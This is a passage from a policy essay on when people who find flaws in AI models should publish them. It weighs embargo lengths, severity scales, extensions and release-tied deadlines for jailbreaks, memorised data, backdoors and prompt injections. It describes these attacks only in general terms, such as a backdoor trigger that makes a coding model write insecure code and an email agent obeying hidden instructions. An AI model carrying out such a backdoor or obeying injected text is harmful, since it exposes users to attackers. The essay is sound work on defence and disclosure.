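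Some flaws are probably much more likely to be rediscovered than others. If a common model finds a flaw on the first attempt, the finder should assume that others know about it or soon will. If finding it took an unusual method and months of work, a longer embargo is easier to defend, but tools improve during the embargo. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. UK AISI has likewise found that open-weight models' lag in cyber capabilities has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released in early to mid-2025. A six-month wait for retraining could therefore outlast any advantage the finder had from using a better model.

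Silvanovich thinks delaying publication does less good than it used to, but still does some in the short term. Her view seems closer to the evidence than a rule that treats every flaw found with AI as already public.

### No measured rate for model flaws

All these figures concern ordinary software. No published study seems to have measured how often people independently find the same jailbreak, memorised text or other model flaw. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty programme through which Anthropic received 113 jailbreak reports, but it does not state how many reported the same jailbreak. A vendor with such reports could use their dates and methods to calculate at least a rough rate of rediscovery.

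The best-known case weighs against long secrecy. Several researchers noticed the behaviour behind the ChatGPT training-data leak within about a month of Milad Nasr noticing it. One case can't establish how often flaws are rediscovered, but there are other reasons to expect rediscovery. Anyone can test a chatbot by typing, without reading code, and OpenAI has already trained a language model to invent attacks on its browser agent.

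For jailbreaks, the rediscovery of one particular prompt may be the wrong thing to measure. When simple combinations of public techniques produce tens or hundreds of universal jailbreaks, an attacker may never find the reported one and may not need it. Ablon's second interpretation then applies, and keeping one jailbreak secret protects people less than a low *r* would suggest.

### A universal jailbreak of a hosted model

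The argument for waiting until retraining is usually weak here, because the vendor can update a classifier first. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a hypothetical developer patches newly found universal jailbreaks every 24 hours, so an attacker gets only a few useful answers before each jailbreak stops working. Real vendors may be slower, but a new model would usually take longer.

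The finder nevertheless has a strong reason to keep the method secret until the filter is ready. For a jailbreak that gives instructions for a weapon, *w* is very small. Suppose a warning would prevent a tenth of the harm and the vendor could block the attack in 14 days. Even at the high rate of 0.02, the best day to publish without a fix would be day 115, so the finder should wait for the filter. Once the filter has also stopped variants of the attack, unchanged weights are a poor reason to keep the method secret.

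If the vendor never responds, the formula gives no useful date, because *w* is close to zero and waiting another day always looks better than publishing. The only strong reason to publish the full method is then to pressure the vendor. Publishing it would be reckless if the jailbreak gives working instructions for a chemical weapon.

### Memorised personal data

Memorised data fits the first premise better than any of the other cases, but the finder has two secrets. The prompt that extracts the data is useful mainly to an attacker, while the fact that the model has memorised private text is also useful to developers and to companies that share data with them.

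When a prompt extracts personal data from a model, the finder should normally keep the prompt secret until the vendor has blocked it. Much of the damage happens the first time someone extracts the data, because an attacker who copies someone's home address still has it after the vendor retrains. This makes secrecy more valuable while the prompt works, and it makes daily harm a poor way to describe the flaw.

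Hiding the general problem until the vendor has new weights is much harder to justify. A company that learns its passwords may be in the training data can change them. People can't change their past addresses, but they can stop giving similar information to services that might train on it. The warning carries some risk because it will also prompt attackers to look for another way to extract the text. But attackers would still have to find a working method, while developers can use the warning immediately.

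### A backdoor in an open-weight model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, switches on. For example, someone might train a coding model to write insecure programs whenever a request mentions a certain company. If someone planted the backdoor, the fourth premise is false from the start, because at least one attacker already knows about it. The chance in the formula that attackers don't know is then zero, so waiting is worse on every day that a warning could help.

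A warning can do a lot of good when a model has a backdoor. People can stop using the affected files, and businesses can check what the model has written for them. The vendor of a hosted model can remove a backdoor from its servers without telling anyone, but the maker of an open-weight model can only publish clean weights and persuade people to replace their copies, which means telling them about the problem. A long embargo would leave honest users running the bad version while the person who planted the backdoor continued to exploit it.

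The finder may still need a few days to confirm the backdoor and ask the platform that hosts the files to remove them. Publishing the trigger is a harder decision than naming the affected version. Publishing it would let other attackers use the backdoor, but people who built their own models from the original weights may need the trigger to test whether the backdoor is still there.

Attackers may not yet know about a jailbreak of an open-weight model, since nobody had to plant it. But retraining does not give the embargo a natural end either, because attackers can keep the old version. Businesses that would install the new version promptly could also add their own filters if the finder warned them sooner. The longest waits for a repair are therefore easier to justify with hosted models, where the repair removes the vulnerable version from use.

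### A flaw shared by several vendors

When a flaw affects several vendors, more people learn about it before publication. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving AI flaw reports don't share them with other organisations by default, so the finder has to notify each affected company. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would send reports to subscribers. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports labelled with the name of one of its models. This would help vendors start repairs at the same time, but it would also let more people know the secret.

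The formula can include the risk of leaks. Suppose outsiders would rediscover a flaw at a rate of 0.0005 a day, and each of 28 informed companies has the same daily chance of leaking it to attackers. The total rate is then 0.0145 a day. If a warning would prevent half the harm, the best day to publish without a fix moves from day 1,386 to day 48. The leak rate is invented, and a careful company might do much better, but even a small risk at each company matters when the finder has to trust so many.

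Bagnall argues, by contrast, for coordinating repairs, though not necessarily publication. Attackers can now more easily turn one project's patch into an attack, so projects that share a flaw have more reason to release their patches together. This matters less for hosted models, though attackers who notice that one chatbot has started to block a prompt can still try it on others.

Waiting for every vendor to retrain would let the slowest one determine the publication date, and the wait becomes harder to justify as others finish. Before any vendor has a fix, users may have no safe alternative, so a warning prevents little harm. Once some vendors have fixed their models, customers of the others can switch. If this raised the share of harm that a warning prevents from 0.1 to 0.9, the best publication day at the lower rate in the first table would move from day 4,605 to day 211, even though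 attackers were no more likely to find the flaw.

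## Deadlines that vary with severity, type of repair or progress

The best day to publish varies so much between flaws that a single deadline will often be wrong. A finder could instead set the deadline by the flaw's severity or the kind of repair it needs, or give every vendor the same deadline and extend it for those making progress.

Under Anthropic's policy for the software flaws it reports to other organisations, vendors get less time for severe flaws but can ask for an extension when a fix is close, and Anthropic can change the date if the repair is exceptionally complex. If the policy also covered model flaws, a dangerous jailbreak that only retraining could stop might qualify for both the shortest deadline, because of its severity, and the most generous exception, because of the complexity of the repair.

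### Severity as a reason for a shorter deadline

A severe flaw can do more harm each day, so it seems natural to give the vendor less time, as Anthropic does with its 30-day and 45-day deadlines.

The formula for the best publication day, e^(−rD) > *w*/*h*, offers little support for varying deadlines with severity, because it depends on the share of the harm that a warning would prevent, not on the total. If a flaw became twice as harmful, publishing too early and publishing too late would both do twice as much harm, and the best day would stay the same. Severity would change the date only indirectly, for instance if attackers searched harder for the most useful flaws.

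Severity is a better reason for the vendor to hurry than for the deadline to change. Paying engineers to work through the weekend costs about the same whatever they are repairing, so the expense is easier to justify for a dangerous flaw. Silvanovich similarly accepts that vendors can reasonably tolerate some minor bugs, such as small information leaks, but Project Zero does not use severity to set publication dates.

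A severity rule also needs someone to judge severity. When Anthropic and a software maintainer disagree, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's assessment, so a maintainer could gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate. That gain is small, and it disappears if Anthropic has credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, because the deadline is then seven days whatever the maintainer's rating. Finders, in contrast, have a reason to overstate severity, since a severe flaw brings more attention and often a larger bounty.

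AI developers usually grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often against criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that one developer might care little about a flaw that another puts in its top category. They also think developers have a reason to understate severity, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They propose that developers publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the relevant field to apply, and ideally offer a right of appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics.

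### The draft scale for cyber jailbreaks

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft rubric of this kind, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Anthropic developed it with the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, and hopes it will let developers and governments describe the risk of a jailbreak in consistent terms.

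An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the assessor asks | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools do the same job, or an expert has to sort good output from bad | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
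| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | The user needs skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public, or very easy to find |

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

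Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. IT Brief New Zealand explains that a technique counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or makes a harmful task substantially easier.

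The severity level therefore depends on when someone measures it. A jailbreak could become less severe during a long embargo without any repair, because other models had caught up. The level also depends on who makes the comparison. Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in Amazon's tests, which suggests a small capability gain. But Anthropic ran that comparison while its own model was offline, so an outside assessor's result would have been more convincing.

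Discoverability is useful for setting a deadline because it bears on how likely others are to rediscover the flaw. This partly answers Silvanovich's objection that ordinary severity ratings don't measure how likely attackers are to find a flaw. However, adding the scores together hides this information. For example, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability has the same total as one that scores 2 on every axis. Secrecy is worth much more for the first jailbreak, because attackers would gain a lot from a technique they probably can't find themselves. A finder choosing a date should look at the four scores separately.

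The discoverability score can be low because of the embargo. Publishing the technique would immediately raise it to the maximum, so the score before publication understates the danger afterwards.

Other developers may adopt a different scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment among the new system's criteria.

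### A severe flaw that is slow to repair

Anthropic gives several reasons for raising a jailbreak above its calculated level. The jailbreak may have produced one especially dangerous result, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, or it may be worse when combined with other jailbreaks that have not yet been fixed. It may also have "no near-term mitigation" because it exploits a fundamental capability that the vendor will need a long time to patch.

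Rating a jailbreak as more severe when its fix requires retraining makes sense as a measure of danger, since attackers could use the jailbreak for longer. It causes problems if the rating also sets the deadline. Suppose a vendor and a finder borrowed Anthropic's software deadlines for a jailbreak rated medium, which would give the vendor 45 days. They then discover that no filter works and the vendor needs to retrain the model, so they raise the rating to high. That shortens the deadline to 30 days, even though the repair will take longer.

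The vendor could reply that a slow repair calls for a later deadline. Anthropic's policy gives this some support, since it lets Anthropic adjust deadlines for "findings requiring exceptional remediation complexity". The need for retraining could therefore be a reason to shorten the deadline and also a reason to extend it. The CJS scale doesn't resolve this because it sets no disclosure dates.

Much of the conflict disappears if the vendor has one deadline for protecting users and the finder has another for publishing the method. Severity is a good reason to protect users sooner, even if the vendor has to switch off a feature or withdraw the model, and slow repair may be a good reason to publish later. The decision is hardest when the only immediate protection is to withdraw something many people rely on. The vendor will resist that, but the more severe the flaw, the weaker its case for leaving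 the model online during retraining.

### Deadlines set by the type of repair

No published proposal seems to vary the deadline according to whether a model needs retraining. The closest rules depend on whether a fix exists, or make exceptions for repairs that are slow for other reasons.

Transluce reserves traditional advance notice for security vulnerabilities, which by its definition must have a feasible fix, be clearly undesirable and let an attacker do concrete harm in the near term. As the finder, Transluce decides whether a flaw meets these conditions. A severe flaw with no feasible fix would not qualify, so the lack of a fix is, if anything, a reason for less secrecy.

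*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that one participant in a workshop on attacks against machine learning wanted users to know about a system's inherent weaknesses so that they could protect themselves. On this view, a secret period benefits society mainly by encouraging vendors to create effective patches, so the case for it weakens when no patch is possible. This argument is persuasive for a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, but less so for one that retraining could remove in four months. It also overlooks that secrecy keeps the method from most attackers in the meantime.

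Anthropic's exceptions for software suggest allowing more time. It will agree on a separate timeline when a repair requires changing a technical specification or when the software is hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure.

Retraining, like changing a specification, may not go much faster with extra engineers. But independent organisations have to agree on a new specification, while a company usually controls its own training schedule. It can bring a training run forward, add a round of post-training, or put a filter in front of the model while it works on the fix. A vendor asking for the same deadline as a specification change should therefore have to show why it can't do these things.

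A rule based on the type of repair would also be easy to exploit, because the finder usually has to trust the vendor about which repair a flaw needs. If retraining came with a deadline several months longer, the vendor could claim that a classifier would not be enough, or choose to retrain because it planned to train a new version anyway. A finder could also exploit the rule by insisting that any filter would be enough.

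For such a rule to work, the vendor would need to list the mitigations it tried, the share of attacks and harmless requests each one blocked, and its plans for training and testing the new weights. If the flaw is a memorised passage, the vendor could also show that the text is in the training data and that post-training did not stop the model from repeating it.

Some vendors will be reluctant to write down their failed repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a developer's record of its model's risks could later help someone sue it for negligence, and a list of failed repairs would be such a record. The vendor might prefer to say only that the problem is complex, and the finder would then be right to treat the request as unsupported.

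### One default date with extensions

Extensions avoid some of these difficulties because nobody has to classify the flaw at the start. The finder sets an ordinary deadline, and the vendor has to ask if it needs more time. Policies differ considerably in what the vendor must show and how much extra time it gets.

| Policy | Ordinary deadline | Extra time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, software flaws reported from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days | 14 days | On request, if the vendor is engaged and making progress as the deadline approaches |
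| Anthropic, flaws that attackers are using | 7 days | 7 days | On request, if the maintainer is actively working on a fix |
| Project Zero, until November 2026 | 90 days | 14 days | On request, if a patch would arrive by day 104 |
| Project Zero, flaws that attackers were using, until November 2026 | 7 days | 3 days | A patch within the grace period |

In every row, the finder can choose whether to grant the time. Anthropic's ordinary extension would allow at most 44 days for a severe flaw and 59 for others, which might be enough for a difficult classifier update but rarely for a new main training run.

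Project Zero's former rule was harder to exploit because it depended on a patch date instead of a judgement about progress. However, its 14-day grace period could leave users less time to install a patch. If the vendor released the patch on day 90, users had 30 days to install it before Project Zero published on day 120. If the vendor used the grace period and released the patch on day 104, Project Zero still published on day 120, so users had only 16 days. The security firm Trail of Bits offers the same 14 days in its vulnerability disclosure policy but publishes on day 104, so users get no time to install a patch released that day. This difference would not matter for a hosted model, because its users have no patch to install.

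"Making progress" is a harder condition to apply to model flaws. A vendor working on a classifier can show that each version blocks more variants of the attack. During retraining, the vendor can show that the run has started, but no one knows whether the new weights will resist the attack until someone tests them. The vendor could truthfully report progress for months and still end up with the same flaw.

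Vendors may also plan to use extra time if they expect to get it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's role in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives vendors 120 days to repair reported flaws. The median repair time was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for outsiders' reports about the Chrome browser was 36 to 45 days in 2026, and 16 to 26 days for reports that credited an AI system with the discovery.

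This is consistent with vendors using most of the time they are given, but doesn't prove that they do. The Zero Day Initiative handles many vendors' products, some of which may be much harder to repair than Chrome, and the medians cover only flaws that vendors fixed. The latest figures also suggest that some vendors are struggling, since the median for 28 repairs over six weeks in 2026 was 148 days, well past the deadline. Still, a finder who grants every request for 14 more days should expect vendors to treat day 44 as the real deadline.

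Project Zero dropped the grace period in November 2026. Deciding who qualified for it was among the negotiations that Silvanovich called "quickly becoming unmanageable", and she wanted a policy that both Project Zero and vendors could automate. Her complaint would matter a great deal to anyone handling the tens or hundreds of universal jailbreaks that researchers have found in some models, but it matters less to an academic team that reports one model flaw a year and has time for a few long emails.

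### A default that leaves the vendor in control

HackerOne is a platform that many companies use to receive flaw reports. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, last updated in July 2026, allow either side to ask to publish a report after the vendor has closed it. In programmes with the default setting, the report becomes public within 30 days if the vendor has marked the flaw as resolved and neither side objects, so the 30 days are not a deadline for the repair. If a repair needs longer, the report "must remain non-public", and HackerOne sets no maximum for this extension.

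As a last resort, a finder may publish without the vendor's agreement if the vendor has gone 180 days without answering a formal request to publish, despite reminders at least every 30 days. The programme's own policy can forbid this, and some programmes do not allow disclosure at all.

The July 2019 version of HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* gave finders more power than the current one does. It said that a report "may" remain private during a long repair, but it allowed the finder to publish after 180 days if the vendor was "unable or unwilling" to provide a timeline for disclosure. The finder could therefore have published even if the vendor kept replying but never named a date. The current version apparently lets the vendor prevent publication just by answering the request.

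This would suit a vendor that wanted to wait for its next model. It could leave the report open until then, and because a finder can formally request disclosure only after the report is closed, the 180 days might never begin. A vendor acting in good faith could need this freedom for a difficult repair, but the finder would have no date to rely on and no way to make the vendor explain the delay.

### Coordinators as judges of extensions

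A third party with no stake in the product or in publishing the flaw could decide whether a vendor deserves more time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give this role to their proposed clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would verify submitters' identities, grade their reports against a common rubric and have outside specialists examine dangerous outputs. It would then notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a "limited embargo that allows reasonable time to fix".

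They don't say how long that would be or whether needing to retrain the model would extend it. They describe the older custom in software security as an embargo of a few months, which suggests they have a similar length in mind. The clearinghouse would also help developers share mitigations, for instance by hosting examples of attacks for training classifiers.

A clearinghouse's big advantage over an individual finder is that it could compare vendors. If four companies blocked the same jailbreak in ten days, the fifth would struggle to argue that it needed a new training run. Published repair times would allow such comparisons in later cases too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these figures could even give regulators a basis for mandatory repair deadlines.

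The clearinghouse's independence would need some protection, because developers would help write the rubric and pay for the bounties. Developers who disliked its decisions could withdraw their money or stop cooperating, so it might hesitate to refuse an extension to a large company.

CERT/CC already does similar work for software and has handled a few jailbreaks. FLARE-AI, the reporting platform built by Longpre and colleagues, produces reports in a format compatible with CERT/CC's. Developers and coordinators can also use it to send status updates to the person who reported the flaw.

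The form includes a question about whether, when and where the finder plans to publish. Coordinators and other recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know about past or imminent publication to decide which reports to handle first. Of the 12 systems the team surveyed, only the CERT/CC and Google forms covered this. A report can also include an embargo request.

FLARE-AI forwards these dates and requests without approving or rejecting them. Longpre and colleagues leave it to policymakers to consider how disclosure timelines should balance researchers' incentives against preventing harm. Their sample report shows why a finder's initial date can be only a rough guide. For the attack that copied the final layer of OpenAI's models, it gives the planned time to publication as 1 to 30 days, but the researchers who actually discovered the attack waited about 90 days.

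CERT/CC could plausibly judge requests for extensions, since it already accepts good-faith progress as a reason to wait. But it turns away some valid reports for lack of staff, and judging a claim about retraining would take more work than most software cases. Its analysts would need to understand the vendor's tests and perhaps see confidential training plans. For now, a finder who doubts a vendor's claim can ask CERT/CC for advice, but CERT/CC can't make the vendor provide evidence.

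### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below combines parts of these designs. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, for a serious flaw in a hosted model.

1. The finder publishes on day 30 if a tested mitigation protects users by then, even if the weights have not changed.
2. If a mitigation is nearly ready, the vendor can get 14 more days by sharing its test results.
3. If the vendor shows that no mitigation is adequate but that new weights will be ready by day 90, the finder waits for them. Day 90 is the limit.
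4. If neither a mitigation nor new weights will be ready by day 90, the finder publishes a general warning on day 30 and keeps a dangerous method private.

In a hypothetical case, a vendor can block a jailbreak with a classifier. It finishes the classifier on day 21 and spends a week testing it on variants of the attack, so the finder publishes on day 30 without an extension.

Suppose a browser agent follows instructions hidden in emails, and every filter the vendor tries also blocks many ordinary messages. The vendor shares these results on day 25 and expects to release an agent with further post-training on day 70. The finder tests the new agent that day and publishes.

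Suppose a model has memorised private text, and the vendor plans to remove it in a new main training run that will finish on day 240. By day 20, a filter blocks the known extraction prompts and variants of them. The finder publishes on day 30, although the text will stay in the weights for another 210 days.

The table compares these dates with those from simpler rules. The severity rule gives every serious flaw 30 days. The extension rule adds 14 days if the vendor is still working on a repair, and the repair rule delays disclosure until the vendor has finished whatever repair it chose.

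| Flaw and planned repair | Severity rule | Extension rule | Repair rule | Illustrative schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak; classifier ready on day 21 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 21 | Day 30 |
| Hidden instructions; post-training finished on day 70 | Day 30 | Day 44 | Day 70 | Day 70 |
| Memorised text; filter on day 20, new model on day 240 | Day 30 | Day 44 | Day 240 | Day 30 |

The rules differ most for the flaws that need new weights. With the browser agent, the severity rule would leave users exposed to a public attack for 40 days and the extension rule for 26. With the memorised text, the repair rule would keep people uninformed for seven months after the vendor had blocked the known method. The illustrative schedule gives the flaw that takes longest to repair one of the shortest embargoes, because it is based on when users will be protected, not on when the vendor will finish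 the repair.

A vendor that wanted 90 days could still deliberately build a poor filter and present the results as proof that filtering can't work. The finder or a coordinator would need to test the filter, or ask why another company's filter did better.

How long to wait in the browser agent's case also depends on how quickly attackers find the flaw. At a rate of 0.0005 a day, there is about a 97% chance that they still don't know about it on day 70, and waiting is almost certainly right. At 0.02 a day, the chance is only about 25%, and the finder should warn users well before day 70, because they could prevent much more than a quarter of the harm by keeping the agent away from their email. Since nobody knows the rate in advance, a second report of the same flaw from someone else should be enough to end the extension.

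## Deadlines tied to the next model release

A finder and a vendor could also agree on a release-tied deadline, under which the finder publishes the flaw when the vendor releases a version trained after the report, or on a fixed final date, whichever comes first. Suppose the finder reports a flaw on 1 March and the final date is 1 August. If the vendor releases a newly trained version on 20 May, the finder publishes that day. If the vendor hasn't released one by 1 August, the finder publishes then.

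There is little sign that anyone has adopted deadlines tied to the next model release, although some finders and vendors may have agreed to them privately. CERT/CC, Project Zero and Anthropic all count days from when a flaw is reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would help finders publish after a fix, but they don't tie the fix to a new model.

*To Err is AI* (2024) describes GRT2, an event at which outside testers reported flaws in the language model OLMo and the safety classifier WildGuard. The team left repairs for the next versions of both models, which it expected to benefit from the reports. But it changed the documentation during the event to rule out legal advice, a use behind two recorded incidents, so users could read about this limitation long before anyone trained new weights.

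### The case for waiting

Vendors fix many flaws together when they train a new version of a model, and they can add examples of a reported attack to the training data for that version. They will test the new version's abilities and safeguards before release anyway, so including the reported attack in those tests adds little work. Retraining the model for one flaw would require a separate round of tests.

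The release is also a convenient time to tell users about the flaw. Someone who learns that an email agent follows hidden instructions can switch to the fixed version that day. If a 90-day deadline expires before the release, the best advice might be to stop using the agent.

Competition gives the vendor a reason not to delay its next release. The vendor might be willing to leave a flaw report open for a year, but it is unlikely to hold back a new flagship model just to keep one flaw secret.

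These arguments are much weaker if the vendor can protect users before the next release. Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report with a new classifier and restored Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, without releasing a new version of the model. The next version came out 62 days later, on 1 September, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. If an embargo had been tied to that release, with a latest date after it, Amazon's researchers would have had to keep the technique secret for those two months, although the classifier was already in place.

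### Which release counts

Recent releases have been so frequent that "the next release" is a poor way to set a deadline. The dates below come from Anthropic, Google, endoflife.date (a community-edited site that tracks OpenAI's models), and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's later announcements.

| Model line | Releases | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
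| Claude Fable (Anthropic) | 5 on 9 June 2026; 5.1 on 1 September; 5.2 on 9 November | 84, 69 |
| GPT Sol (OpenAI) | 5.6 on 9 July 2026; 6 on 22 September; 6.1 on 29 September; 6.2 on 17 November | 75, 7, 49 |
| Gemini 4 (Google) | Argon on 13 October 2026; Carbon on 10 November; Hydrogen on 12 November; Neon on 18 November | 28, 2, 6 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open-weight) | 5 August 2025; no successor listed by late November 2026 | More than 470 |

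An agreement that lets someone publish a flaw at the next model release has to name the model line. Google made four Gemini 4 models generally available in 36 days, but they were not successive repairs of one model. Hydrogen, for instance, is a cheaper model for everyday work. If any Gemini 4 release counted as the next one, someone who reported a flaw in Carbon on the day it came out could have published two days later, when Hydrogen appeared. Google could hardly have trained Hydrogen in response to the report.

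A deadline tied to the next model release also has to specify the kind of training the fix requires. Removing memorised text takes a new main training run, but post-training may be enough to fix a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

A model released under a new name may not have been retrained. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different names and safeguards, but Anthropic says they share an underlying model. A developer can also start serving a different model under an existing name. After Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, it redirected requests for that name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so a finder who retested the flaw under the old name would have been testing a different model.

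Outsiders can rarely tell how much training a new version received. The date a model's training data ends is one clue. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026, while Fable 5.1's data runs to June. But Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 the same January date as Fable 5, so a higher version number doesn't always mean newer data. Two versions with the same date may still come from different main training runs, and the date doesn't show when post-training ended.

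Vendors seldom announce when training begins. In July 2026, however, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said "We are now training Gemini 4" (9to5Google, 2026). Based on past releases, 9to5Google expected the model in November or December, but Google made Argon generally available on 13 October. Finders who planned around the usual schedule would have expected the release weeks too late.

A finder also can't tell from a release date whether the vendor addressed a reported flaw. Apple's notice for iOS 13 listed the Face ID flaw it had fixed. But Google's release notes for the Gemini 4 models describe their abilities, prices and settings, so a finder would have to test each model to know whether the flaw was gone.

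### If the new version has the same flaw

The next model may well fail a retest, as Anthropic's would have after the company tried to train away many-shot jailbreaking. If the finder publishes on release day anyway, users have no safer version to switch to, which removes much of the reason for tying the deadline to the release.

A failed retest should not change the latest date for disclosure. If the finder instead waited for the following release, a failed repair would give the vendor another two or three months of secrecy. If that version failed too, the embargo might continue indefinitely.

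Many fixes will only partly work. An attack that worked 60% of the time on the old version might work 5% of the time on the new one. The finder and the vendor would do better to choose a pass mark before either sees the results, such as no more than two successes in 200 attempts with variants of the attack.

### When the old version stays available

Vendors often sell the old model alongside the new one for months. The table shows how long customers could use both through the vendor's API, the interface programmers use to build on a model.

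| Old version | Successor's release | End of the old version | Days of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Carbon, 10 November 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash, 2 September 2026 | By 8 October 2026 | Up to 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Not before 9 June 2027 | At least 281 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 394 |

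Google's overlaps are short because it redirects requests. From 15 December, it will send requests for Argon to Carbon, so customers will move to the new weights without changing their software. However, Carbon may do more reasoning on difficult tasks, which can make answers slower and more expensive.

The other two vendors give customers more time. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. OpenAI could use that exception to withdraw a model early because of a dangerous flaw.

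Long notice periods are reasonable because switching models takes work. Fable 5.1 introduced three changes that can break software written for Fable 5, and OpenAI advises customers to compare the two models' outputs, speed and cost before switching.

When a vendor keeps selling the old model alongside the repaired one, the risk depends on who chooses the version. With a prompt injection, the potential victim chooses, so a company whose agent reads email can protect itself by moving to the repaired model. With a jailbreak or an attack that extracts memorised text, the attacker chooses and will use the old model. If the finder publishes the attack method on the day the repaired model is released, the method may keep working for as long as the vendor sells the old one.

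The vendor could keep a filter on the old version until retiring it. Fable 5 is now a "legacy" model, which Anthropic defines as one that "will no longer receive updates". It's unclear from this definition whether that includes updates to the classifiers around the model, so a finder would need to ask Anthropic.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that reproduced books for Ahmed and colleagues, illustrates the problem. Anthropic removed it from the app but kept it in the API until 19 February 2026, more than two months after the researchers' 90-day period ended and after their paper had come out.

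Even a retirement date may cover only part of a model's use. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude models, sets its own retirement dates, and so does Google for the versions it manages. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown. Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again, which could bring back an old flaw.

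Nobody can retire every copy of an open-weight model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its open V4 models in April 2026, R&D World reports. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, DeepSeek deprecated two older model names on 24 July, and its hosted service redirects them to V4 Flash. Redirecting a name changes the model for hosted customers but not for anyone running a downloaded copy, including attackers.

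### When there is no next version

Some models go a long time without a successor. Anyone who had reported a flaw in gpt-oss when it came out in August 2025 would still have been waiting for the next open-weight version more than 15 months later. This can also happen with smaller hosted models. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it still listed Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, as its current small model.

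A vendor may also abandon a product. OpenAI shut down its video model Sora 2 in the API on 24 September 2026, six months after announcing the decision, and endoflife.date lists no replacement. An embargo that could end only with the next release would keep a finder waiting even though nobody could use the flawed model through that service. The embargo should therefore also end when the vendor retires the affected version.

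### A report that misses the training data

A flaw reported a few days too late for one release can go unrepaired for several months, until the next one. Suppose training and testing take 60 days and a new version comes out every 75. A report that arrives just before the vendor finalizes the training data leads to a repaired model in about 60 days, while a report that arrives a day later leads to one in about 135.

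Suppose a finder tells Anthropic on 6 July 2026 that Fable 5 can recite private letters. This case is invented, and there is no evidence that the model has this flaw. Suppose also that Anthropic finalized the main training data for Fable 5.1 on 30 June, with the letters still in it, and built Fable 5.2 on the same main run. The shared run is an assumption, but a plausible one, because Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the date for both models.

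| Date | Days since the report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | −6 | Anthropic fixes the training data |
| 6 July 2026 | 0 | The report arrives |
| 1 September 2026 | 57 | Fable 5.1 comes out with the letters in its weights |
| 4 October 2026 | 90 | Latest date, if the parties agreed on 90 days |
| 9 November 2026 | 126 | Fable 5.2 comes out with the same flaw |
| 9 June 2027 | 338 | Earliest retirement of Fable 5 |
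| 9 November 2027 | 491 | Earliest retirement of Fable 5.2 |

If the deadline were the release of any new version, the finder would publish on 1 September, when the newest model still had the flaw. If it were the release of a version without the letters, with no latest date, the finder would still be waiting to publish after Fable 5.2. Had the finder reported the flaw 13 days earlier, on 23 June, Fable 5.1 could have come out without it 70 days later.

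The missed release also leaves three models with the flaw instead of one. Waiting for Anthropic to retire all three would take at least 491 days, and cloud services might keep them for longer.

The result could be different for a jailbreak. Anthropic might have added examples of the attack during post-training in July or August, and Fable 5.1 could then have resisted it despite its June data cutoff. The finder and the vendor therefore need to know when the vendor will finish the training stage that matters for the repair, which they usually can't learn from the published cutoff date.

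### What would make the rule enforceable

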